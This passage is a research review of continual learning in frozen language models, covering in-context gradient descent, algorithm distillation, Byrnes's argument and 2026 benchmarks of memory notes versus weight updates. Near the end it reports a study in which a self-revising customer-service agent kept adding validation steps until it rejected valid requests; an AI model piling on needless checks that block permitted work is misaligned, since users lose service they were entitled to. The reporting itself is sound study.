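If θ is set so that F carries out a step of gradient descent, w improves with every example while θ stays the same. Similarly, a laptop can train a network without changing the wiring of its processor. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) describe the weights as encoding a learning algorithm, while loops of recurrent signals hold what the network has learned, like short-term memory.

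Suitable weights therefore exist, but training also has to find them. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used gradient descent to train a recurrent network on quadratic functions. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and it learned to improve its predictions by updating its internal state. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Goedeke, Gilra and Memmesheimer pretrained networks that could then learn a new pattern of activity by imitation while their weights stayed fixed. The networks could keep producing the pattern after the teacher's feedback stopped.

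These networks had little to learn, since a quadratic function has only a few coefficients. They also had an advantage over a transformer, because a recurrent network can overwrite w any number of times. In a transformer, each layer uses what the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones. The token the model outputs is the only information that passes from the top layers back to the bottom ones.

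### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Transformers can still learn some things from their context while their weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using a simple problem. The context contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule y = Wx, and then a new input x whose y the model has to predict. W differs in every context, so the model can't have stored the answer in its weights.

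The usual method is to start with W = 0 and reduce the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) ∑ᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

W₁ = (η/N) ∑ᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

and the prediction for the new input is

W₁ x = (η/N) ∑ᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can compute this last sum directly. The layer produces a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token in the context. It then adds up the values, weighting each one by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x and the values are the yᵢ, the result is the sum above. The layer therefore outputs the prediction that W₁ would have given, without having to compute W₁.

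With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and η = 0.4, gradient descent gives W₁ = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2 and predicts 6. For the same input, the attention layer gives the first example a score of 3 and the second a score of 6, so it also predicts 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. One step is enough here only because 0.4 is the ideal step size for these numbers. In general, the layer also replaces each yᵢ in the context with the error that remains under the new W, so the next layer can take another step, and K layers can take K steps.

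von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a single layer on a stream of random problems, each with ten examples and never the same twice. Its predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly, even on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for one layer of this type and data of this type, the lowest possible training loss belongs to weights that carry out one gradient step.

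Ordinary language models show something similar. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing linear regression, though not very well.

The match with gradient descent is exact only in a simplified setting, where the layers lacked the softmax, a rescaling step that real attention layers apply, and each token contained both an input and its answer. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers combine inputs and answers this way in their first layers, but they expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. If each layer takes one step of gradient descent, a model with 100 layers gets about 100 steps before it produces a token, while training by reinforcement learning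 can take millions. Byrnes cites this work in support of his own side, as evidence that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He thinks it might reproduce what a person could learn in about a minute.

### Copying a learner from its history

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to get a transformer to imitate a much longer process. They ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on thousands of small tasks and saved each learner's whole history, from its first clumsy attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action by minimising

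L(θ) = −∑ₙ ∑ₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

where n numbers the histories, oₜ is what the learner sees at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards. The learner improves along the way, so the best prediction of its next action is an action slightly better than those in the context. The team then froze the transformer and gave it new tasks with an empty context, which filled up with its own attempts.

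| Task | What the agent has to discover | Number of possible tasks | Result with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Which of ten levers pay out | Odd levers usually paid in training, even levers in the test | Nearly as good as the original algorithm |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 81 | As good as RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | 6,561, fewer than 2,000 of them in training | Near the best possible |
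| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, seen as images | Unlimited | Within 13% of RL² |

RL², a rival method, trains a network to learn across several attempts by using reward instead of imitation. A transformer trained only on expert play failed on most of these tasks. Like the networks trained only on efficient taxi routes, it had no examples of how to recover from mistakes.

The transformer began to improve in context when its context held roughly one full attempt at a task, and it needed a context of two to four attempts for near-perfect learning. It also learned from fewer attempts than the algorithm it copied, though the original algorithm ended up slightly better. One reason the transformer learned faster is that the original ran many agents at once and pooled their experience. Each agent's own history therefore showed unusually fast progress, and the transformer copied that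 pace.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that a simple rule could explain the Dark Room result. The 81 tasks differ only in where the goal is, so an agent can do well by going back to where a rewarded attempt in the context ended, or wandering if there was none. A transformer that has learned this rule can search one kind of room but has not learned a general method of learning. The post's author would have been impressed if an agent trained on Dark Room had then learned a different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. The bandit result is harder to dismiss, because the rewards moved to levers that were seldom rewarded in training, but a short rule could also explain it: try the levers and repeat what works.

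*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that the method requires thousands of training runs to produce the histories. The ability to learn in context is also unstable, and may fade as training continues and the model comes to rely on what it has stored in its weights.

Byrnes distrusts this whole line of research. He compares the published results to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat the boss in a video game and then beating it yourself in two, which shows that you learned how to beat the boss but not that you learned how to learn. As a better test, he proposes cutting off the histories well before the teacher masters the game, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving past the best play it saw. One of his readers reported a small result of the right kind, in which a recurrent network that had learned to imitate a bandit algorithm over 50 steps continued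 to learn up to step 100.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes set out his own case in March 2026, with a thought experiment about the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games from the score alone. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a; w) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a move it changes its weights w by

w ← w + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w)] ∇Q(s, a; w)

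The bracket is a version of the temporal-difference error that Sutton described to Patel, and α is the step size. Byrnes imagines that a transformer watches this program learn to play Breakout, from a random start through a million steps, and that we then freeze the transformer and let it play. He is confident that it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than the program ever had, and in different ways.

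Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that needs unlimited computing power, could imitate a deep Q-network as it learns. It searches through every program that could have produced the data, including the network's learning algorithm. With enough data, it would identify that algorithm and could then keep running it. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, limited to what a transformer can compute in a forward pass, a single run from the context to the next token. The search ends at whichever forward pass imitates the deep Q-network most closely. With its weights frozen, that transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what happens when the deep Q-network changes its weights millions of times.

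Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, with code that changes the weights. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it. He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or after a month of learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the process that changed him, at least not well enough to follow someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data.

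He then imagines placing a textbook on a wholly new science in a model's context, and predicts that the model would "absolutely not" be able to understand, criticise and extend the science. In his replies to readers he gives a more concrete example, in which a developer removes linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training data, then gives the model several linear algebra textbooks. Each concept in them rests on others, so a sentence about row operations on a matrix means nothing to a reader who knows neither term. A student overcomes this in weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads. The notes she writes along the way would have been of little use to her when she started. The model, however, comes to the textbook and its own notes with "fresh eyes" at every token.

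For his largest example, he borrows Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of a century would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Frozen models with very long contexts would not, because each new science would exist only in their contexts, and they could not understand it well enough there to build the next one.

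Byrnes's argument does not cover systems that update their own weights. He also takes no position in it on how much of a current model's skill comes from imitation. That omission matters because developers now also train models extensively by reinforcement learning. In his replies, Byrnes extends the claim to models trained this way, saying that no kind of training can teach a frozen model to learn continually.

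### Whether such a learner exists

Byrnes's argument comes close to showing that a frozen transformer cannot be an open-ended learner if it has to answer in a single forward pass. When each step of learning depends on the result of the one before, the steps have to run in sequence, and however the model is trained, the pass has only as many stages as the model has layers. The argument would be much stronger if it ruled out open-ended learning for every frozen transformer.

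A model can get past this limit by writing, because each token it writes feeds into the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 100,000 tokens runs through ten million layers in sequence. Byrnes accepts that a model could simulate any program this way, so a frozen learner is possible in principle. He denies that realistic training would produce one or that anyone could afford to run it.

His argument about imitation is a good one. If a learner improves steadily over a million moves and the transformer sees 1,000 at a time, each window shows a thousandth of the improvement. The transformer can predict almost perfectly by estimating the player's current skill and playing at that level, so training does little to make it learn the rule that makes the player better. Human writing is an even worse record of learning, because it mostly contains people's conclusions and doesn't directly record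 the changes in their brains.

Byrnes's extension of his argument to reinforcement learning is less convincing. As one of his readers pointed out, if a task is long and has unfamiliar parts, a model can earn the reward only by learning along the way, so training on such tasks favours models that learn in context. RL² is a small-scale example. Byrnes answers mainly that simulating millions of weight updates would take far too much computation. This counts against a model that copies deep Q-learning step by step, but training by reward could produce a model that learns in some other way that suits it better.

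### Reading with fresh eyes

The longest exchange under Byrnes's post was about the linear algebra textbook. A reader argued that a model could work out an idea in its upper layers and write it down as a clear sentence. The bottom layers would then take in the sentence quickly on later passes, and its stored activations would work much like updated weights. Byrnes replied that the sentence would be one more line in the textbook, which already explains that a matrix is a linear transformation. If no book could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass, the model's own notes couldn't either.

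The reader agreed that the conclusion followed but doubted the premise that no such explanation could exist. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers and to try another when one fails.

Byrnes and the reader disagree about whether a model can condense what it has understood into notes. Suppose a context defines a new operation a ⊕ b = 2a + b, and then defines a ⊗ b as (a ⊕ b) ⊕ b. A model that works this out once can write down that a ⊗ b = 4a + 3b, and later passes need only that formula. Definitions could build on one another for a hundred levels without making any pass harder. The reader is right if the ideas of a new science simplify like this. But notes will not help much if some of those ideas make sense only to a mind that can handle all the levels at once, as Byrnes thinks is true of linear algebra.

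Some of the evidence he offered in March now looks weaker. He wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, but OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has since introduced a new construction. The proof drew on decades of theory that the model had in its weights, so producing it is still some way short of mastering an unknown science from a book.

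Byrnes does not count models' everyday successes as evidence against his view, because he says they involve no learning. He argues that someone who had read code day and night for a century could do METR's eight-hour tasks just by recombining familiar pieces, without learning anything new. This may be true, but it means that hardly any ordinary task could prove him wrong. The linear algebra experiment he proposed could do so, but he said at the time that nobody had done it.

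### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Another reader suggested that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising beliefs in the light of evidence. On this view, pretraining gives the model a range of hypotheses h about what kind of text it is reading, each with a prior probability. The context then changes those probabilities, and the prediction is an average:

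p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∑ₕ p(xₙ₊₁ | h, x₁, …, xₙ) p(h | x₁, …, xₙ)

If in-context learning works like Bayesian inference, a frozen model can learn anything to which it gives some probability in advance. Suppose a hypothesis starts at one in a million, and each example in the context is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After 20 examples the odds are about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how long the context is.

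Byrnes replied that the truth about a wholly new science would lie far outside the model's range of hypotheses. This is plausible if the hypotheses are a fixed list of known subjects, but less so if the model can combine familiar parts into new rules, as it does in von Oswald's regression problems, which have the form y = Wx with a new W each time. But every problem had that same form, and training had prepared the network for exactly that. Nobody knows how far a large language model's range of hypotheses extends beyond its training data.

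One commenter accepts much of what Byrnes says but doubts that it will matter for long. The commenter had often argued that in-context learning alone would not be enough, but admitted that this view had led to worse predictions about AI. They now lean towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or distilling a model's own reasoning into its weights, will be enough for continual learning. If so, the claim about context alone could still be true, but it would lose most of its practical importance.

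### How much a context can hold

A context can supply only a limited amount of new information. If a model's vocabulary has 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. A million tokens carry at most 17 million bits, or about 2 MB. A model with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 54 GB, about 25,000 times as much.

The true gap is different because both the context and the weights carry less information than their maximum. Text is partly predictable. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter on average, each token provides only two bits, and a million tokens provide 250 kB. The weights don't make full use of their 16 bits, since developers can often round them to four with little loss. They would still be thousands of times larger than the context.

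The bound applies to everything the model has learned since its release, if it must all fit in a single context. Once the weights are fixed, the model's behaviour depends only on the context, and there are at most 2^17,000,000 different contexts of a million tokens, so a frozen model can't learn another 54 GB of unrelated facts this way. Images are a partial exception because they usually enter a model as lists of numbers rather than as tokens from the vocabulary.

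The activations that a model stores for its context can take up far more than 2 MB. A model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token would need about 262 GB for a million tokens. But the model computes all of those numbers from the tokens and its weights, so they hold no information about the world beyond what the tokens and weights already contain.

The bound is also a poor guide to how skilled a model can become. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet starting from the rules alone, AlphaZero, a later game-playing program, became stronger than any human. Nearly everything in its weights came from computation. 2 MB is also enough for a textbook on a new science, and even for the deep Q-network in Byrnes's thought experiment. The 2013 version had roughly 680,000 weights, or about 1.4 MB at 16 bits each. But simulating its training in text would take an absurd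 amount of computation. If the model wrote out every weight as one token after each update, a million updates would take 680 billion tokens.

Limited context capacity is therefore a serious problem for a frozen model that has to remember a great many details, but a smaller one for a model that has to master a subject. A model mastering a subject also needs room in the context for what it works out, written in a form it can use in a single forward pass.

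### Longer contexts

Amodei is more optimistic about context than almost anyone else in this debate. In the interview with Patel, he said in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought in-context learning, together with the broad knowledge a model gains in training, might be enough for his country of geniuses, though he wasn't sure. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

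How long a million tokens lasts depends on the job. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that it covers at most half an hour of computer work if the model records its experience as screenshots. Ten million tokens would cover about six hours, and ten billion about eight months. If text and audio are enough to represent the work, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of it. An AI video editor would use tokens at close to the screenshot rate, while an assistant that plans deliveries by email would use them at close to the text-and-audio rate.

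Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said that few people complain that Anthropic's programming agent lacks experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what earlier engineers learned. Most jobs have no such record. This is a fair objection, but it is about missing records, and a model that stayed in a job for months could build its own.

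Patel also said that users find models get worse with very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to engineering, saying that a model may fail on long contexts because its developer trained it on shorter ones, and that the stored activations take up a lot of memory. On the figures above, 40 million tokens would need about 10 TB of memory for a single user, although developers can reduce this.

A longer context does not guarantee more learning. Sinha and colleagues gave models a running-total task and found that length alone hardly affected the largest ones, which supports Amodei. But those models still did worse when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, unless they reasoned before answering. A long context full of a model's own work will contain many mistakes, and a person would consider them some of the most useful material to learn from.

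## Written notes and weight updates compared

When a model's past work no longer fits in its context, it can still use notes that a harness saves for it. The frozen-core claim is that these notes are not enough for continual learning. In 2026 several research teams tested systems that use such notes, and some compared the notes directly with training the weights.

### How a harness carries a lesson forward

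After a task, the model writes a note. The harness stores the note, retrieves it when it seems relevant and puts it in the context, where the model conditions its next answer on it. Let m be the stored notes, e the record of the finished task and f any feedback on it. Writing and storing amount to

m ← W(m, e, f; θ)

and the model draws its answer y to a new task x from

p(y | x, R(m, x); θ)

where W writes notes and R retrieves them. The weights θ stay fixed, but they appear in both lines because the same model usually writes the notes and later uses them. A model that does either job badly will learn little.

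In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran this cycle at a simulated bank. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and has to make the right changes to the bank's database. It can search the bank's rules, which are spread over about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent finds out whether it succeeded and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It files the rule under the question a future agent would probably ask when it needed that rule. The harness ignores any note the agent tries to save before the feedback arrives, so a confident mistake can't be stored as a fact.

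Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes based only on whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when the harness also supplied the correct actions after each failure. With the same corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral reached 28.9% when it read Sonnet's notes instead of its own.

So a frozen model can improve on the job from feedback that a real bank might produce. But the agent met the same 97 situations repeatedly, with only the conversation varying, and the corrections contained the answers. Notes from one task also didn't clearly help with others. Every task ran once before any ran twice, so late in the first round the agent could consult notes from dozens of other tasks. In that round, Mistral solved nine tasks with corrections and six without any notes, while Sonnet solved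 26 with corrections and 22 without notes. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system, think this is because each task depends on its own rule.

### Where lessons get lost

A lesson helps only if all four steps of the cycle work. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, about a third of lessons would be lost (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Some real harnesses do much worse.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) looked at what three publicly available harnesses had stored while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna solved puzzles that kept coming back in new versions. One harness kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which the model never did, even though the instructions explained this. Another stored general advice that made no difference to later puzzles, and the third never moved anything into its long-term memory.

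An agent can fail to store new facts simply because its memory is full. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents remembered facts from old conversations. One harness, Hermes, has a built-in memory that rejects new facts once it is full. The model DeepSeek-V4.1 answered 51% of questions correctly in Hermes and 91% in Claude Code. Adding a memory system without this limit raised the Hermes score to 74%.

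A stored note may also never reach the model. In one of the puzzle experiments, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle. The harness showed it six notes at the start of each session, before the puzzle was revealed. Those notes included the rule it needed in only 40 of 154 cases.

Even a good note in the context may not help a model much. Lenton and colleagues had GLM write notes for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Qwen did barely better with the notes than without them until both models received detailed instructions on how to write and reuse them.

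Engineers could quickly fix the storage limit, and probably the retrieval fault too, so those failures show flaws in particular products. A model's failure to recognize what is worth writing down, or to use what it reads, is stronger evidence for the frozen-core claim, because both abilities depend on the weights.

### One budget for notes and weights

Lenton and colleagues designed their benchmark so that any kind of learner could take it. It uses puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. The learner sees a new input grid and must produce the output. It can either submit an answer and find out only whether it was right, or ask for an example of the rule being applied.

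A learner loses one point for each wrong answer and one for each example it asks for, up to eight of each. If it fails to solve the puzzle, it loses all 16 points. A learner that asks for two examples, makes one mistake and then succeeds loses 3 of its 16 points, or about 19%.

The learner works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so an old answer is useless but a remembered rule is valuable. The team then freezes whatever the learner has accumulated and gives it two final tests. One has 100 new grids that follow the same 25 rules, and the other has 100 rules the learner has never met. The score is the share of the budget that learning has saved,

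S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U is the budget the learner uses and U₀ is what the same system uses if the team wipes its memory before every puzzle. A learner that spends 30% of its budget instead of 40% has saved a quarter.

| What the learner carries forward | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
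| Its own notes, with expert instructions | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Copies of the examples it paid for | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| One tested program per rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| GLM's notes, with expert instructions for both models | 34% | about 0% | – | – |
| Weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% | – | – |

On familiar rules, both models did worse with their own notes than with a plain cache that replayed old examples for free. The expert instructions told the model to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and run it next time. These instructions made GLM's notes about three times as useful, and with them GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% in all three harnesses. Notes could therefore hold what the models needed to remember, but a person had to work out what to save, which was Patel's complaint about his own tools.

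On new rules, only the 29% from trained weights differs measurably from zero. Notes could in principle have helped here too, because the new rules share many basic operations with the familiar ones, but no model wrote a good guide to those operations.

The comparison favours weight updates in one important way, because Qwen's training gave it far more information than whether its answers were right or wrong. The team let Qwen attempt each puzzle and recorded what GLM, the stronger model, would have replied at every point. GLM could also read the expert instructions, which Qwen never saw. The team then trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen to imitate GLM's replies. Attempts to train Qwen without a teacher, by reinforcement learning or by distilling its own outputs, failed.

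Some of the gain also came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside the harness and 31 in a simple loop without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it must have got better at the puzzles too.

Still, the team gave notes much the same advantage. In one run, GLM had the expert instructions, solved 98% of the puzzles and left all its notes and programs for Qwen. Qwen could use them on the rules they described, but they didn't help with new ones. With the same teacher, Qwen therefore gained some general skill from training but not from the notes. Qwen's saving on new rules also rose to 40% when it trained on two users' puzzles, covering 50 rules, though four users brought no further gain.

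### Copying past attempts into the context

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues reported much better results for context in the same month, in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). They also used Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a file system in a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so its score depended on what it had learned from earlier ones.

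The team's best method without training copied one successful attempt at each earlier task into the context, word for word, until the context was full. The team didn't ask the model to write notes. They compared this method with reinforcement learning on a LoRA adapter, using rewards from the agent's own attempts.

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Past attempts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
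| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File system | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context accounts for most of the improvement. Training the weights adds 2.2 points on average, and the two averages being compared have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. On the file system, combining training with past attempts did worse than past attempts alone. Training helped more when the context also contained failed attempts, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8%, with a gain in all 20 runs the team compared. The training method also mattered, since self-distillation on its own slightly lowered the average, to 27.1%.

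With past attempts in its context, the agent almost stopped reading the apps' documentation, apparently because it could see how it had called the apps before. On the database, it also checked its work less and less. In one run's final task, all 16 attempts submitted an answer without first running a query, while the agent with no memory ran one every time. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking but not the needless lookups. This is plausibly because it rewards successful attempts and checking helps attempts succeed, though Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether the checks caused the higher scores.

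### Why the two November studies seem to disagree

Both teams used the same small model, but one found that the model's notes were almost useless, while the other found that its past attempts helped more than training did. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what an earlier task could teach. Files in a code repository stay in place between tasks, so a record of earlier work shows where to look in the next one. ARC puzzles have no such shared surroundings, so only general skill carries over when the rule changes.

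The teams also measured different kinds of transfer. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested agents on new tasks in a familiar environment. This is harder than applying a known rule to a new grid, but easier than facing a new rule, because the agent's records already contain some of the facts it needs. The two studies do not contradict each other about what happens when the agent needs facts that its records lack.

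The feedback also differed. In the four environments, the agent made 16 attempts at each task in every round and received graded results, such as how many tests its code had passed. With this feedback, reinforcement learning raised its success by about eight points without a teacher. On the puzzles, a learner got one word of feedback per answer, and weight training worked only when the learner had a teacher's replies to copy. How well a deployed model could learn through its weights may depend as much on its users' feedback as on the training method.

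In both studies, unedited records of what happened worked well. In one, a cache of examples outscored the models' own notes. In the other, whole past attempts raised a weak agent's score from 29% to 49%. The problem seems to be the summaries that the models write themselves.

### When the world changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested what happens when something the agent has learned stops being true, which neither of the studies above did. It compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, left the weights unchanged. GEPA rewrites the instructions that come before every question and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a running list of tips.

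In one test, the model was taught tool use, financial question answering and biology, one after another. GEPA's accuracy on finance rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly to its starting level when the model moved on to biology. A form of self-distillation, in which the model trains on new material while staying close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

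The study tested the methods on about 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on a set that hadn't. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the correct one. GEPA, a note-based method, learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning picked up some of the changes without a comparable loss, but it did badly in a third test, predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise. On filings from later years, self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy, while both note-based methods got worse.

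The study concludes that notes alone are insufficient in most of these cases. That conclusion is fair for the notes it tested, which had to fit on one page that the model read before every question. Neither method could search a large store for the one fact that had changed, which is how most people would use notes for this job. Notes did better in a fourth test, where an agent carried out chains of actions in an email program. ACE's tips raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

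*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests both systems based on retrieval and systems based on training. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, covers news, changes to programming tools and the changing details of a user's life. Besides recall, the questions test whether a system can replace an outdated belief, combine a new fact with older knowledge, or use a fact that the question never mentions. For example, a note about a warehouse in Leeds is easy to find when a dispatcher asks about Leeds, but much harder to find when she asks how many vans she needs on Friday. Both kinds of system failed in systematic ways.

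Stronger models have trouble with outdated beliefs too. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models sequences of related problems in six fields. Experts checked that each sequence was realistic and offered something to learn. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names and prices in a mix of cents and dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent knows becomes wrong. The team often saw agents keep an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

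To separate learning from ability, the team ran each system with and without its memory and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with memory, so one that scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it had to keep up to date itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from its history and 7.8% from a notepad, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad than with its history. Adding Mem0, a memory system that extracts and retrieves facts automatically, gave GPT-5.4 almost exactly the same gain as its history. On studies of disease outbreaks, even the best system learned almost nothing from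 one problem to the next, apparently because chance correlations misled it.

### Notes that get worse with revision

An agent that works for years can't keep every record in its context, so it eventually has to condense them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that repeated condensing harms performance. They began with 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. They then gave it the correct solutions and had it revise a set of lessons after each puzzle. After several rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 54%. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

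The input was identical, so the rewriting caused the damage. Zhang and colleagues identify three causes: the model lumps together experiences that have little in common, draws lessons that fit only the cases it has seen, and drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "Leeds closes at three on Fridays" becomes "Leeds closes at three", and a later revision cannot recover the missing words.

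Performance also declined in more capable agents that had full control over their own memory. The team ran four models for 400 steps on a stream of ARC puzzles and let them inspect, rewrite or delete anything they had saved.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
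| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher than it did without notes. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, had the least to gain and finished ten points below its starting score. For a continual learner, this is worse than gains that level off early, because the agent would have done better to stop taking notes.

Keeping the original records avoided most of the harm. Agents that could choose between keeping a record and summarising it mostly kept it, and were twice as accurate as agents forced to summarise. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this a lasting solution, because the records grow without limit and old cases are hard to apply to a new kind of problem.

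Agents can also make their own procedures worse by revising them. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let a customer-service agent rewrite its workflow while it practised difficult requests. The agent kept adding validation steps, each a reasonable response to a particular failure, until it started rejecting valid actions. Afterwards it handled 41.8% of simple requests. An agent that had to preserve the main features of its original workflow handled 52.8%, and it also did better on the difficult requests. Yu and colleagues found similar losses when agents revised their skills, memory or weights, so keeping knowledge in text does not by itself protect it from something like catastrophic forgetting. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested three other methods of self-revision on tasks that shift over time, and Lenton and colleagues cite it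 as evidence of severe forgetting.

Keeping original records and protecting what already works are ordinary engineering remedies. They suggest that the decline is a flaw in current methods rather than an inherent limit of frozen models. But both protect old knowledge by limiting how freely the agent can reorganise it, and an agent would need to reorganise its knowledge to form new concepts.

### How far the results reach

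The direct comparisons between notes and weight updates all used Qwen models with eight or nine billion parameters. Frontier models were tested only with notes, partly because outside researchers can't freely train them. Several of the findings about notes also held for frontier models, which benefited from notes at the simulated bank, failed to save useful ones in the puzzle harnesses, and damaged their own lessons by rewriting them.

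Jung and colleagues ran the broadest test, putting ten models through 30 simulated workdays with various harnesses and memory systems. Every model did better with memory than without it, in every combination. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 48.6% correctly without memory, 60.4% with the harness's own memory and 74.0% with the best added system. In 11 of 50 cases, however, an added memory system did worse than the harness's own.

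The advantage of weight updates is harder to extrapolate to frontier models. Qwen's training taught it to operate a harness, which a frontier model can already do, so the same training might add less. A frontier model would also have no stronger teacher to imitate. But a more capable model might learn more from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Nobody has published an experiment that would settle this.

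On present evidence, notes can meet the first demand on a continual learner, keeping new information, if the harness saves the right things and finds them again. They also meet part of the second, getting better at a job. Agents improved at recurring situations and at new tasks in a familiar environment, sometimes by a lot. This is enough to reject any version of the frozen-core claim in which a frozen model can't learn at work at all.

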